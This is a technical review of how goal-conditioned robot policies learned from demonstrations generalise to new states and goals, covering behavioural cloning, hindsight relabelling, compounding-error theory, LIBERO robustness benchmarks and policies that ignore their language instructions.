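# How goal-conditioned embodied agents generalise from demonstrations to new goals and states, and where composition fails

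## Goal-conditioned policies, demonstrations and what counts as new

An embodied agent is a system that senses and acts in a physical or simulated world, such as a robot arm at a kitchen counter or a simulated character in a maze. A goal-conditioned agent also receives a description of what it should achieve, so it can do many tasks. Many such agents learn by imitation. A person, a planning program or another agent does the task repeatedly, a recorder stores the sensor readings and motor commands, and a learning algorithm fits a rule that reproduces those commands. No set of recordings covers every situation and goal, so the agent's usefulness depends on how it handles those that the recordings left out.

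In *Rearrangement*, Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020) proposed a standard task for the field, in which an agent must bring a physical environment into a specified state. Examples include setting a table and loading a dishwasher. A smaller example, an agent putting a mug in a cupboard, is enough to introduce the terms here.

### States, goals and policies

The *state* s of the kitchen is everything about it that affects what can happen next, including the angles of the robot's joints, the position of the mug and how far the cupboard door is open. The agent rarely has access to the full state. It gets an *observation* o, typically one or two camera images plus the joint angles, which doesn't show the shelf behind a closed door. An *action* a is a command. In the robot-arm experiments in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), an action was four numbers, three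 for where the gripper should move and one for the distance between its fingers. A *trajectory* (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, o_T) is the resulting sequence of observations and actions, and a *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of someone or something doing the task. The *horizon* is the number of steps between the start and the goal. Putting away a mug may take hundreds of steps if each action lasts a fraction of a second, or five if each is a whole movement such as a grasp.

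A *goal* g is a test on states, which Andrychowicz and colleagues write as a function f_g(s) that equals 1 when the state s satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. A goal can fix one property of the state and leave everything else free. For the mug, f_g(s) = 1 whenever the mug is inside the cupboard, wherever the tea towel is.

A *goal-conditioned policy* π(a | o, g) assigns a probability to each action, given the current observation and the goal. *Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning for Robot Manipulation Tasks* (2020) explains that the policy needs the goal because a robot in front of a bin of objects cannot tell from the image which one to pick up. Likewise, a robot that sees a mug on a table may need to go to the cupboard or to the sink, depending on the goal. Many papers write π(a | s, g) instead, which assumes that the agent observes the whole state. Batra and colleagues let the policy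 also depend on all earlier observations and actions, because one view of a house leaves much out, a condition known as partial observability.

### What each form of goal leaves open

Batra and colleagues use separate notation for the set of states a user would accept and the specification the agent receives. Most problems with goals come from mismatches between the two. According to *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), the earliest conditioned policies took a future state or an image as the goal. Language became popular as language models improved, and some later systems took drawn trajectories or sketches.

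The most exact way to specify a goal is to give the coordinates of the target state. Somebody has to measure where the mug should end up, and a complete list of coordinates would also fix irrelevant details, such as the final angle of the robot's elbow. Designers usually give coordinates only for the objects that matter.

A goal image requires only a photograph, but it can leave out part of the goal. A photograph of the tidy kitchen with its cupboard shut does not show the mug, so it would match a kitchen with the mug in the bin equally well. Batra and colleagues note that an image gives no information about objects out of view and is a poor way to ask for one object inside another. The same image can also over-specify the goal, as Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RT-Sketch*, because it records the light and the tea towel along with the mug, and the policy has to identify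 which pixels matter. They used a hand-drawn sketch of the desired scene instead, which omits most of the irrelevant detail. With distracting objects on the table, human raters scored the sketch-conditioned policy 1.63 times as high as an image-conditioned one for spatial alignment with the goal, and 1.5 times as high for semantic alignment.

A sentence is the easiest kind of goal to give, but also the least precise. "Put the mug in the cupboard" doesn't specify which shelf to use, which way up the mug should stand or whether to close the door. Sometimes the sentence is clear enough, but the policy's internal representation of it blends the options together. In *CompCPZ*, Zhang, Hafez and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that is told to place a cup near the red plate or the blue plate and may stop midway between them, near neither. One practical fix is to mark the intended object in the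 image. Some policies in *MolmoB0T* (2026) accept both an instruction and the object's pixel coordinates in the first camera frame.

A single demonstration, such as a video of somebody putting a mug away, shows a result and a way of reaching it, but not which of these the agent should copy. If the person moves the mug around a kettle, the detour may be part of the request, or the kettle may simply have been in the way.

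Recent systems differ in how far a goal image alone can direct a robot. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) froze a robot policy and changed only its goal image. When the new image showed the bins for toy cars and plush toys swapped, the robot reversed its sorting. *GIFT* (2026) took a policy that had learned from language instructions and fine-tuned it with goal images. A version without the language had 0% success on both grasping and stacking, probably more because of the policy's earlier reliance on language than because of images as such. Sundaresan and colleagues trained a policy on visual goals with no language, and in simple scenes it performed similarly to a language-conditioned policy.

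### Behavioural cloning

The plainest way to learn from demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*: treat each recorded moment as a supervised learning example, with the observation and goal as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. In the maximum-likelihood form that Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, give for fully observed states, and with o in place of s, the objective is

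max over π of E₍ₒ,ₐ,g₎∼D [ log π(a | o, g) ]

where D is the collection of demonstrations and E is the average over examples from it. If the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.5, that example contributes log 0.5, about −0.69. At a probability of 0.9 it contributes about −0.11. Training pushes the average towards zero, and so pushes the policy towards the demonstrator's choices.

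This formula rewards agreement with the demonstrator at each step, but has no term for whether the mug reaches the cupboard. It also covers only the combinations of observation and goal that occur in D. It doesn't specify what the policy should do for any other combination, so the policy's behaviour there depends on how the network generalises from what it learned.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy with a reward instead of a demonstrator's actions. The agent acts, the reward signal scores the outcome, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. It can therefore find actions that no demonstrator took, but somebody must design the reward, and training usually takes a large number of trials. A *vision-language-action (VLA) model* is a robot policy built on a vision-language model, which is a network already trained on large collections of images and text.

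### Hindsight relabelling

Demonstrations are expensive, and there is a cheap way to get more from each. Suppose that a robot puts the mug away in five steps:

- s₀: the mug is on the table and the gripper is elsewhere
- s₁: the gripper is at the mug
- s₂: the gripper holds the mug
- s₃: the mug is in front of the open cupboard
- s₄: the mug is on the shelf, still in the gripper
- s₅: the mug is on the shelf and the gripper is clear

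With s₅ as the only goal, the trajectory yields five (state, goal) training pairs, one for each state in which the robot acted. But the robot also reached s₃, so its first three actions demonstrate how to get there. *Hindsight relabelling* treats any state that the trajectory reached as if it had been the goal. State s₀ has five later states that can serve as goals, s₁ has four, and so on, which gives 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 pairs. A trajectory of T steps yields T(T + 1)/2 pairs, so one of 100 steps yields 5,050.

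*Bridging Language and Action* (2023), a survey of robot manipulation from language, presents this as a standard part of goal-conditioned imitation. Sundaresan and colleagues used only some of the pairs, taking the last image of each trajectory as its goal. They converted these images into synthetic sketches to relabel 80,000 demonstrations that had originally come with sentences.

The technique became well known through reinforcement learning. Andrychowicz and colleagues motivate it with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right but would have scored had the net stood further to the right. Their algorithm, Hindsight Experience Replay, stores each attempt with its original goal and again with goals that the attempt did reach. They tested it on a simulated arm that had to push a box, slide a puck to a distant spot, and lift a box to a point in the air. The reward depended only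 on whether the object had arrived. The learning algorithm solved none of the three tasks without relabelling and solved all of them almost perfectly with it. Random later states from the same attempt worked best as substitute goals, and states from anywhere in the agent's past worked worst.

Goal-conditioned supervised learning keeps the relabelling but uses no reward, applying the cloning objective directly to the relabelled pairs. This works even without a demonstrator, because an agent can relabel its own unskilled attempts and imitate them.

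Relabelling has three limits. It needs a way to name a goal that a given state satisfies, which is trivial for images, since the image itself can be the goal, but harder for language, where a person or model has to describe what happened. The relabelled actions also may not be good ones. If the demonstrator carried the mug past the sink on the way to the cupboard, the policy learns that detour as the way to the cupboard. Most importantly here, the start and goal always come from the same trajectory. Relabelling two five-step trajectories with no state in common gives 30 pairs, but none of the 72 ordered pairs that run from a state in one trajectory to a state in the other.

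### Kinds of novelty

"Generalises to new situations" can mean at least five things. The table gives one example of each.

| What is new | What the demonstrations contain | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| State | The mug stands upright on the table | The mug lies on its side at the edge of the sink |
| Goal | The mug goes to the cupboard or the sink | The mug goes into the dishwasher |
| Pairing of a familiar start and goal | Some runs move the mug from table to counter, others from counter to cupboard | The mug goes from table to cupboard |
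| Horizon | One mug to put away | Six mugs to put away |
| Combination of parts | Red mugs and blue bowls | A blue mug |

Joining pieces of different demonstrations to reach the goal in the third row is called *stitching*. The rows overlap in practice. A new pairing often makes the task longer, which gives small errors more time to carry the robot into new states. A failure with six mugs may therefore be due more to these errors than to the number of mugs.

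Testing each kind of novelty separately requires an environment in which the experimenter can change one thing at a time. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025) introduces Labyrinth, a maze environment built for this purpose. The experimenter can move the start while keeping the walls fixed, or change the walls while keeping the start and goal fixed, and the optimal action is known for every cell.

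### Systematicity and productivity

The ideas in the last two rows of the table have a longer history in the study of language. *Compositional generalisation* means success on new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) found in *Compositionality decomposed* that researchers were using the idea in incompatible ways, and split it into five forms that can be tested separately.

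*Systematicity* is the recombination of known parts and rules. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". Hupkes and colleagues test it with pairs of words that meet two conditions. Each word appears in the training data only in contexts without the other, and the combination is plausible given the rest of the data. The blue mug meets both conditions if every blue object in the demonstrations was a bowl and every mug was red. *Productivity* is the extension of a skill beyond the length or size covered in training. It also requires recombination, but the test separates examples by length, so the model trains on short sequences and is tested on longer ones.

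The remaining three forms are *substitutivity* (whether the result stays the same when a part is swapped for a synonym), *localism* (whether the model works out small parts before the larger whole) and *overgeneralisation* (whether the model applies a rule even to exceptions).

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the scheme to agents that stack blocks. New arrangements test systematicity, more blocks test productivity, and blocks of a new colour test substitutivity. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues (2026), in *Beyond Mimicry*, use the same example for imitation learning. They imagine an agent that has seen demonstrations of two-block towers built from red, blue and green blocks. The tests add a purple block, require a tower of four, or reverse a familiar order. Two agents could have the same overall score even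 if one handles the purple block but not the taller tower and the other does the opposite. *Beyond Mimicry* is a position paper that proposes this way of testing generalisation but reports no experiments.

The idea of recombining known parts applies less neatly to robots than to sentences. In language, a synonym has the same meaning as the word it replaces. A robot can grip a purple block just as it grips a red one, but if no demonstration contained purple, an instruction to use the purple block requires the agent to recognise a new colour, which is no longer recombining known parts. Physical actions also depend more on their objects. The grip that suits a mug may fail on a bowl, whereas "brown" means much the same in front of "dog" and "cat". Gavenski and colleagues therefore restrict the benchmarks to those in which a "grasp" works identically for every block, a condition few real kitchens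 would meet. They also require the evaluation to distinguish failures to recognise the block, plan the sequence and carry out the movement.

### Why held-out examples settle so little

The usual check in supervised learning is to hold out a random share of the data, train on the rest, and test on the held-out share. A good score is evidence that the policy will do well on further examples *from the same source*. It does not guarantee success on any row of the table, because the score is an average over the situations the source produces, and situations it never produces have no weight in that average. Two policies that act identically wherever the demonstrations go and differently everywhere else will get the same held-out score, though one of them may be useless with the blue mug.

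Ghugare and colleagues make the argument precise for new pairings. Suppose one group of demonstrators only moves mugs from table to counter, and another only from counter to cupboard. No single trajectory then runs from table to cupboard, however many the groups record. They conclude that supervised methods have guarantees only for tests drawn from the training distribution. A network may still extrapolate correctly without a guarantee, but this has to be tested experimentally.

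Language experiments had already shown that how well a model appears to generalise depends heavily on how the data is split between training and test. On SCAN, a 2018 dataset of simple navigation commands that Hupkes and colleagues review, the recurrent networks of the time were almost perfect when the split was random. The same kind of network did very poorly when the test set contained longer action sequences than those in training, or combined words with others when they had appeared only in isolation during training.

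For embodied agents the familiar benchmarks can be weaker still, because a new episode may hardly differ from an old one. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, Gavenski and Rodrigues recorded one successful sequence of actions and replayed it blindly in 100 new episodes. The average score was −104.87, and anything above −110 counts as solving the task. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they found the most similar recorded state at each step and copied the expert's action, which scored 3,530 against the expert's 3,536. Neither procedure involves learning, so a high score on such a test is poor evidence that an agent has learned.

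Gavenski and Rodrigues's mazes are harder to solve without generalising. Behavioural cloning with an 18-layer image network reached the goal in 100% of the training mazes but only 53% of unseen ones, although all the mazes had the same size and the same start and goal cells. They conclude that the agent did not learn to navigate. That conclusion is debatable, because a smaller network scored 2% on unseen mazes after 1,000 passes through the data and 34% after 10,000, so a good part of the initial failure came from too little training and too small a network.

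### Measuring success and its loss

*Success rate* is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal. On physical robots it is often measured over few episodes. When Andrychowicz and colleagues moved their lifting policy from simulation to a real arm, it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with noise in its observations, it succeeded in all five. The improvement is plausible, but a policy with a true success rate of 60% would also succeed in all five trials about 8% of the time.

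*Partial task progress* gives credit for completing part of a task. Batra and colleagues score each episode between 0 and 1 by how fully the objects satisfy the goal. If the goal is to have the mug in the cupboard and the door shut, with both conditions weighted equally, an agent that puts the mug in the cupboard but leaves the door open scores 0.5. This distinguishes it from an agent that never found the mug. However, the measure can overstate progress, because an agent that does nothing also scores 0.5 if the door was shut at the start.

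The *generalisation gap* is performance under training conditions minus performance under the new conditions. Kirk and colleagues define it with expected reward, GenGap(π) = R(π, train) − R(π, test), but success rates can replace rewards. They warn that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero, since it is equally bad everywhere. In the maze results, cloning with the larger network has a gap of 47 percentage points (100% against 53%), cloning with the smaller network and short training has a gap of 35 points (37% against 2%), and soft Q imitation learning has a gap of 4 points (4% against 0%). Ranking by gap alone would put soft Q imitation learning first, although it has the lowest success rate of the three in both conditions. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main figure, with the gap as a supplement.

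A gap is also a single number for a single kind of change. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Gavenski and colleagues propose a *generalisation boundary*, which is the greatest distance from the training conditions at which the success rate still meets a chosen threshold, such as 90%. For block towers, they suggest counting the deletions and insertions that turn one list of blocks into another. The idea is attractive, but the boundary can hide failures at shorter distances. With a 90% threshold, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time at distance 1, 40% at distance 2 and 92% at distance 3 would get a boundary of 3. Distance also does not measure difficulty. Replacing a blue block with a yellow one counts as 2, a deletion and an insertion, while adding a block to the tower counts as 1, even though the taller tower may well be harder for a robot to build.

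## States the demonstrations never visited

Behavioural cloning trains a policy on the states the demonstrator reached. Once the policy controls the robot, its own actions determine which states come next. Suppose the demonstrators always gripped a mug by the middle of its handle, and the policy closes the gripper 5 millimetres off. The mug hangs at a slight angle, which no demonstration shows, so the policy's next command is less reliable than its last. The mug tilts further, the camera image looks even less like those in the demonstrations, and the robot may knock the mug against the shelf. Researchers call this *compounding error*. A policy that also takes its own history as input can make mistakes even in a familiar state, because a history of repeated failures looks unlike any demonstrator's. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in an earlier system.

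### How fast errors can grow

Let T be the horizon, and let ε be the probability that the policy picks a different action from the expert in a state that the expert would visit. If each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost of an episode, then the cloned policy π and the expert π* satisfy

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Ross and Bagnell proved this bound in 2010. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate it and note that it is tight, meaning that on some tasks the extra cost grows with the square of the horizon T. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of later steps that the mistake can spoil.

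With T = 500 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 250, half the largest possible cost. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε = 0.5. A policy that acts correctly until its first mistake and wrongly ever after falls between the two. It completes all 500 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰), and on average it gets about 107 steps wrong. A policy that is right 99.9% of the time on held-out demonstrations can therefore be wrong on about a fifth of its steps in use.

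Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to remove one factor of T. It first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. It then runs that policy, records the states that it reaches, and asks the expert what to do in each of them. These answers join the earlier data, a new policy trains on everything, and the cycle repeats. The data soon include tilted mugs, each paired with the action that straightens it. The guarantee is

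J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

where ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected over N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1 and ε_N = 0.001, the main term is 0.5, compared with 250 for cloning.

This improvement assumes that the expert can answer for any state, that the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT, and that the training loss is strongly convex, which is generally untrue of deep networks. Mistakes also have to be recoverable. If the robot can smash the mug, u may be as large as T, and the bound returns to 250. Because ε_N covers the awkward states that the learner got itself into, it may well exceed the error rate on clean demonstrations, and at ε_N = 0.01 the main term is 5.

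### Two revisions to the theory

The square of the horizon comes partly from counting errors step by step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, looked instead at the probability that the policy departs from the expert anywhere in an episode. If the total reward for an episode lies between 0 and R, a departure can cost at most R, however early it happens. For a policy trained with the log-probability objective given earlier for behavioural cloning, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the shortfall in reward is at most

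8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies that training could choose between. The horizon does not appear. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound, and doubling the length of the task leaves it unchanged. If the robot instead earns up to 1 at every step, then R = T and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon, but still not to its square.

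The result requires an expert that always acts the same way in the same state, a set of candidate policies that includes the expert's, and a single network for all steps, so that |Π| does not grow with T. Human demonstrators are rarely that consistent, and for experts whose actions vary, the bound shrinks only with the square root of n. Foster and colleagues also proved that under their conditions no algorithm that queries the expert, including DAgger, can do better in general. They note that such queries may still help in practice, for example when the network cannot represent the expert's behaviour exactly. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the shortfall did not increase with task length.

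Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that this kind of guarantee needs the policy to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. That is realistic for a game controller with a few buttons, but a robot command is a real number. If the expert moves the gripper 20 millimetres, the policy may move it 20.1, so nearly every step departs slightly from the expert's. They proved that in some control problems the penalty then grows exponentially with the horizon. This holds even in stable systems, where the effect of a single push dies away, if both the expert and the learned policy respond smoothly and without randomness.

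Their proof uses two systems, and corrections that steady one destabilise the other. The demonstrations stay too close to the intended path for the learner to tell which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. If an error of a hundredth of a millimetre grew exponentially, by 2% at each step, it would reach about 20 centimetres after 500 steps.

This is a worst case, and the walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested also has continuous actions. The theorem shows that stability alone doesn't protect a cloned policy, but not how often such systems arise with real robots. Simchowitz and colleagues have a stronger result for some unstable systems, where no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid exponential growth.

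### Four remedies and what they cost

DAgger's corrections cover exactly the states where the policy goes wrong. However, the expert has to say what the robot should have done in thousands of odd situations, and the robot has to run an unfinished policy to find them. Early policies also reach states that a better one never would, so Ross and colleagues let the expert take some of the actions in early rounds. Foster and colleagues note that access to an expert during training is costly or infeasible in many applications.

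A demonstrator can also supply recoveries in advance, by starting from a poor grip or nudging the mug and then correcting the error. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain cloning avoids most compounding of errors if the expert's corrections stabilise the system and the demonstrations spread out enough around the intended path. But the demonstrator has to guess which mistakes the policy will make, and much of the effort goes into situations that may never arise. If the recordings include the mistakes as well as the recoveries, cloning copies both unless somebody marks the bad actions. Methods that learn from suboptimal demonstrations with feedback use such marks.

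In *action chunking*, the policy predicts a sequence of actions, and the robot carries out several of them before the policy observes the state again. With chunks of eight actions, a 500-step task needs 63 decisions. During a chunk, a slightly wrong state can't cause another wrong decision, and in a stable system the first error has time to fade. Simchowitz and colleagues tested chunking on a simulated system designed to be hard to imitate. Plain cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, drifted less, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. Sending no commands at all still led to smaller errors than any learned policy, so the test is better evidence of how chunking works than of its value on ordinary tasks. However, the robot can't respond to changes until the chunk ends.

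Varying the starting positions of the arm and the objects is the simplest remedy, because it needs no expert on call and no deliberate mistakes. But it needs more demonstrations, and the number of combinations rises quickly. Ten arm poses, ten mug positions and ten camera angles make 1,000 starting scenes. It also varies only the beginning of the task, so if the mug slips halfway to the cupboard, the arm may still face a state that no demonstration covers.

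### LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus

Many tests of these problems use LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks that Liu, Zhu and colleagues released in 2023. Its four standard suites have ten tasks each. One varies the starting position of a bowl that the robot must move to a plate, another varies which grocery item goes into a basket, a third varies the goal, and the last has longer tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. The test scenes closely resemble the training scenes, and many models now succeed more than 95% of the time.

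*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the scenes in LIBERO while keeping the tasks the same, producing 10,030 variants in seven categories. The table gives success rates in percent for two VLA models from 2024, OpenVLA and π₀, and for OpenVLA-OFT, a 2025 refinement of OpenVLA, trained on all four suites together. On standard LIBERO, these models scored 76.5%, 94.2% and 97.6% respectively. The last column gives results for OpenVLA-OFT after further training on more than 20,000 demonstrations in altered scenes.

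| What changed | OpenVLA | π₀ | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT with altered training scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8 | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5 | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0 | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Lighting | 8.1 | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Background textures | 34.8 | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Image noise | 15.2 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 |
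| Object layout | 28.5 | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| All tasks | 15.6 | 53.6 | 67.9 | 79.5 |

The robot's starting pose is the most direct test of a new state, and all three models did badly on it. Extra training nearly solved the camera problem but raised success from new poses by less than nine points. One possible reason is that moving the camera changes only the picture, while moving the arm also changes which actions are correct. The layout results fit this explanation, since several models handled added clutter well but failed when the target object had moved. Fei and colleagues take these failures as evidence that the models had memorised positions. The high scores for reworded instructions are partly misleading, because a model can succeed without using the instruction. The related benchmark LIBERO-PRO also exposed this weakness.

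Success falls as the changes become more severe, but LIBERO-Plus measures severity indirectly. According to *See What Matters* (2026), four reference models attempted every task, and the number that succeeded determined which of five difficulty levels the task received. Fei and colleagues' plots show success dropping from level to level. Part of that drop follows from how the levels were defined, and the plots don't show how many degrees a camera can turn before a policy fails. Their blackout test gives a cleaner comparison. With only the outside camera blacked out, three models still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of episodes. With the wrist camera blacked out too, success was close to zero.

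Newer models do better overall. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested a version of the VLA model ABot-M0 trained only on standard LIBERO. It scored 96.75% there and 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus, about what OpenVLA-OFT reached with extra demonstrations. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.3% for a policy that reuses internal computations from earlier successes. However, a model can get a high total while failing every task in one category. Only 1,550 of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus tasks change the robot's starting pose (*DIVA*, 2026), so a model could fail all of them and still score almost 85%.

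### Disturbances during execution

A change made before the robot starts gives the policy an unfamiliar but stable scene. In real kitchens, things also move while the robot is working. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) includes 22 kinds of change before the start and 20 kinds of disturbance during execution. It tested 17 policies on eight LIBERO tasks, and disturbances during execution lowered success by 26.5 percentage points on average.

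The next table compares OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT with two models from 2026. MolmoAct2 is a VLA model, and LingBot-VA also learns to predict how the scene will change. Each cell gives two success rates in percent, the first with a change before the start and the second with a disturbance during execution.

| Category | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | MolmoAct2 | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions and shapes of objects, obstacles | 25.2 / 20.6 | 44.1 / 42.8 | 63.8 / 58.6 | 52.2 / 77.3 |
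| Clutter and surroundings | 37.6 / 41.9 | 82.0 / 63.1 | 85.0 / 74.2 | 86.1 / 81.5 |
| Observations | 34.4 / 41.3 | 46.3 / 80.4 | 65.1 / 90.3 | 35.7 / 90.5 |
| Timing and execution of commands | 0.0 / 53.6 | 0.0 / 85.3 | 0.0 / 90.4 | 86.7 / 96.8 |
| Robot state and grasps | 54.0 / 29.9 | 66.5 / 57.6 | 85.0 / 79.0 | 98.3 / 59.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 67.5 / 63.8 | 94.6 / 95.4 | 94.6 / 94.2 | 97.1 / 96.7 |
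| Average | 33.9 / 36.4 | 58.9 / 64.6 | 71.2 / 76.9 | 68.7 / 81.8 |
| Undisturbed | 64.6 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 98.5 |

Average scores have risen, but some weaknesses remain. With a camera displaced before the start, MolmoAct2 succeeded in about 16% of episodes and LingBot-VA in 6%, both below OpenVLA's 20%. Results from LIBERO-Plus and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* differ on whether a wrist camera helps here. Removing it from OpenVLA-OFT cut success with a changed camera from 56% to 10% in LIBERO-Plus, but raised it from 15% to 65% in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*. This is probably because LIBERO-Plus moves only the outside camera, so the wrist camera can compensate, while *LIBERO-Pro2.0* moves different cameras in different cases, including the wrist camera.

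LingBot-VA has the best average under disturbances during execution, but its success rate varies widely with the type of disturbance. When an obstacle appeared on the route, it succeeded in about 93% of episodes, compared with 9% for Cosmos Policy, another 2026 model. When the simulator took the object from the gripper and put it back within reach, as if the robot had dropped it, LingBot-VA succeeded in only about 1% of episodes, while MolmoAct2 succeeded in about two-thirds.

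To find out whether policies use what they see after a disturbance, the researchers briefly froze the camera image when the disturbance happened. When an object was dropped, π₀.₅, a successor to π₀, succeeded 65.3% of the time with live images and 19.4% with frozen ones. When there was an obstacle on the route, however, four of the five policies tested did better with frozen images. Cosmos Policy, for example, succeeded in 50.0% of episodes with frozen images and 9.0% with live ones. This suggests that the unfamiliar image did more damage than the obstacle itself, which is how compounding error begins.

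Three simple recovery strategies had mixed results with the same five policies:

- *Replaying* a sequence of actions that had worked without the disturbance lowered average success by 17 to 41 percentage points. It worked almost every time for most policies when the disturbance had affected only the cameras, and almost never when the target had moved.
- *Returning the arm* to its earlier pose changed the average by less than three points for four policies and lowered it by 32 for OpenVLA-OFT.
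- *Pausing* raised success by 19 to 28 points for four policies and lowered it by 16 for OpenVLA-OFT.

When the target moved, Cosmos Policy succeeded 98.1% of the time with a pause and 21.7% without one, compared with 97.5% when undisturbed. The gain from pausing is hard to interpret as recovery, because a pause gives the policy no new information about where the target went. The disturbance may have ended or reversed during the pause.

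How often policies observed the scene mattered less than the theory might suggest. Across five disturbances that require a new plan, average success was 21.6% when policies carried out every action in a predicted chunk before observing again, 24.1% when they observed again halfway through, and 19.2% when they did so after an eighth of the chunk. Some policies did better with short intervals and others with long ones. Observing more often helps only if the policy can respond correctly to what it observes.

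Combined disturbances appear to do far more harm than single ones. Five policies succeeded 70% to 88% of the time when the object fitted more tightly in its container and 87% to 99% of the time when the object had a new colour, but only 9% to 13% of the time when both changes were made together. The paper concludes that robustness to single changes does not reliably carry over to combinations. Fei and colleagues also found that pairs of changes did more harm than their separate effects would predict. The size of the drop calls for some caution, though, because a policy that always solved one of the eight tasks and always failed the other seven would score 12.5%, which is close to the observed rates. Some of the combined scenes may be nearly impossible.

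Training on disturbed scenes helped substantially. The researchers fine-tuned π₀.₅ on 800 demonstrations with disturbances and 800 ordinary ones, then tested it on tasks whose disturbed versions it had not seen. Average success over five kinds of disturbance rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from obstacles on the route, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. Success rose from 78.7% to 91.7% when the arm's pose changed, from 61.9% to 68.8% when objects were moved, and from 8.1% to only 20.8% when cameras were displaced. The ordinary demonstrations covered all 40 LIBERO tasks, so the policy had been trained on the test tasks and had to transfer only its handling of disturbances.

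## Policies that ignore the goal they are given

The tests so far changed the scene but kept the task. When the instruction changes and the scene stays the same, many policies with high LIBERO scores still perform the old task. The way people collect demonstrations explains much of this failure.

### Why training may not reward reading the goal

Suppose demonstrators always put a mug in the cupboard in one kitchen and a bowl in the sink in another. The observation then determines the goal, g = h(o). For any policy π(a | o, g) that fits these data, we can define a second policy π′(a | o) = π(a | o, h(o)). The second policy ignores the goal it is given but assigns every recorded action the same probability as the first, so both have the same behavioural cloning loss.

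To measure how much the goal can help in general, let O, G and A be the observation, goal and action at a random step of the demonstrations. The entropy H(A | O) is the average uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows the observation. The best average log-probability that a policy can reach is −H(A | O) without the goal and −H(A | O, G) with it. The most that training can gain from the goal is the difference, the *conditional mutual information*:

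I(A; G | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | O, G)

The mutual information between goal and action given the observation, I(G; A | O), equals H(G | O) − H(G | O, A), so it cannot exceed H(G | O), the uncertainty about the goal that remains after seeing the scene. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to explain why robot policies ignore language.

With one task per scene, H(G | O) = 0 and the goal adds 0 bits of information about the action. If a kitchen instead has two equally likely tasks, one starting with a move left to the mug and the other with a move right to the bowl, the best policy without the goal gives each move a probability of 0.5, so H(A | O) = 1 bit. With the goal, the correct move is certain and H(A | O, G) = 0. The goal therefore adds 1 bit at that decision, or 0.69 in the natural logarithms used earlier for the cloning objective.

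The goal provides that one bit of information only once per demonstration. After the gripper has moved left, the next image shows which task is under way, so the goal is redundant. Averaged over 100 steps, the gain is 0.01 bits per step. The gain is even smaller when one task is rare. If only one demonstration in 100 goes to the bowl, the goal provides about 0.08 bits at the decision. Using the instruction can therefore reduce the training loss very little, even when the dataset contains several tasks per scene.

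A policy can still learn to follow the goal when the value is 0 bits, although Lian and colleagues write as if it must ignore it. A network that takes the task from the instruction would fit the data just as well as one that takes it from the scene, so the outcome depends on which input is easier for the network to use. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, note that a typical VLA model receives dozens of language tokens and hundreds or thousands of image tokens, which may favour the image. They call inferring the task from the scene a *vision shortcut*.

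### Success without any instruction

Lian and colleagues tested the argument by training a VLA model on LIBERO with every instruction hidden. On the three suites where each scene has one task, it succeeded 90.2%, 99.6% and 86.0% of the time, compared with 97.8%, 98.8% and 92.0% for the same kind of model with instructions. In the goal suite, where ten tasks share a scene, success fell from 97.4% to 9.8%, about what choosing a task at random would give.

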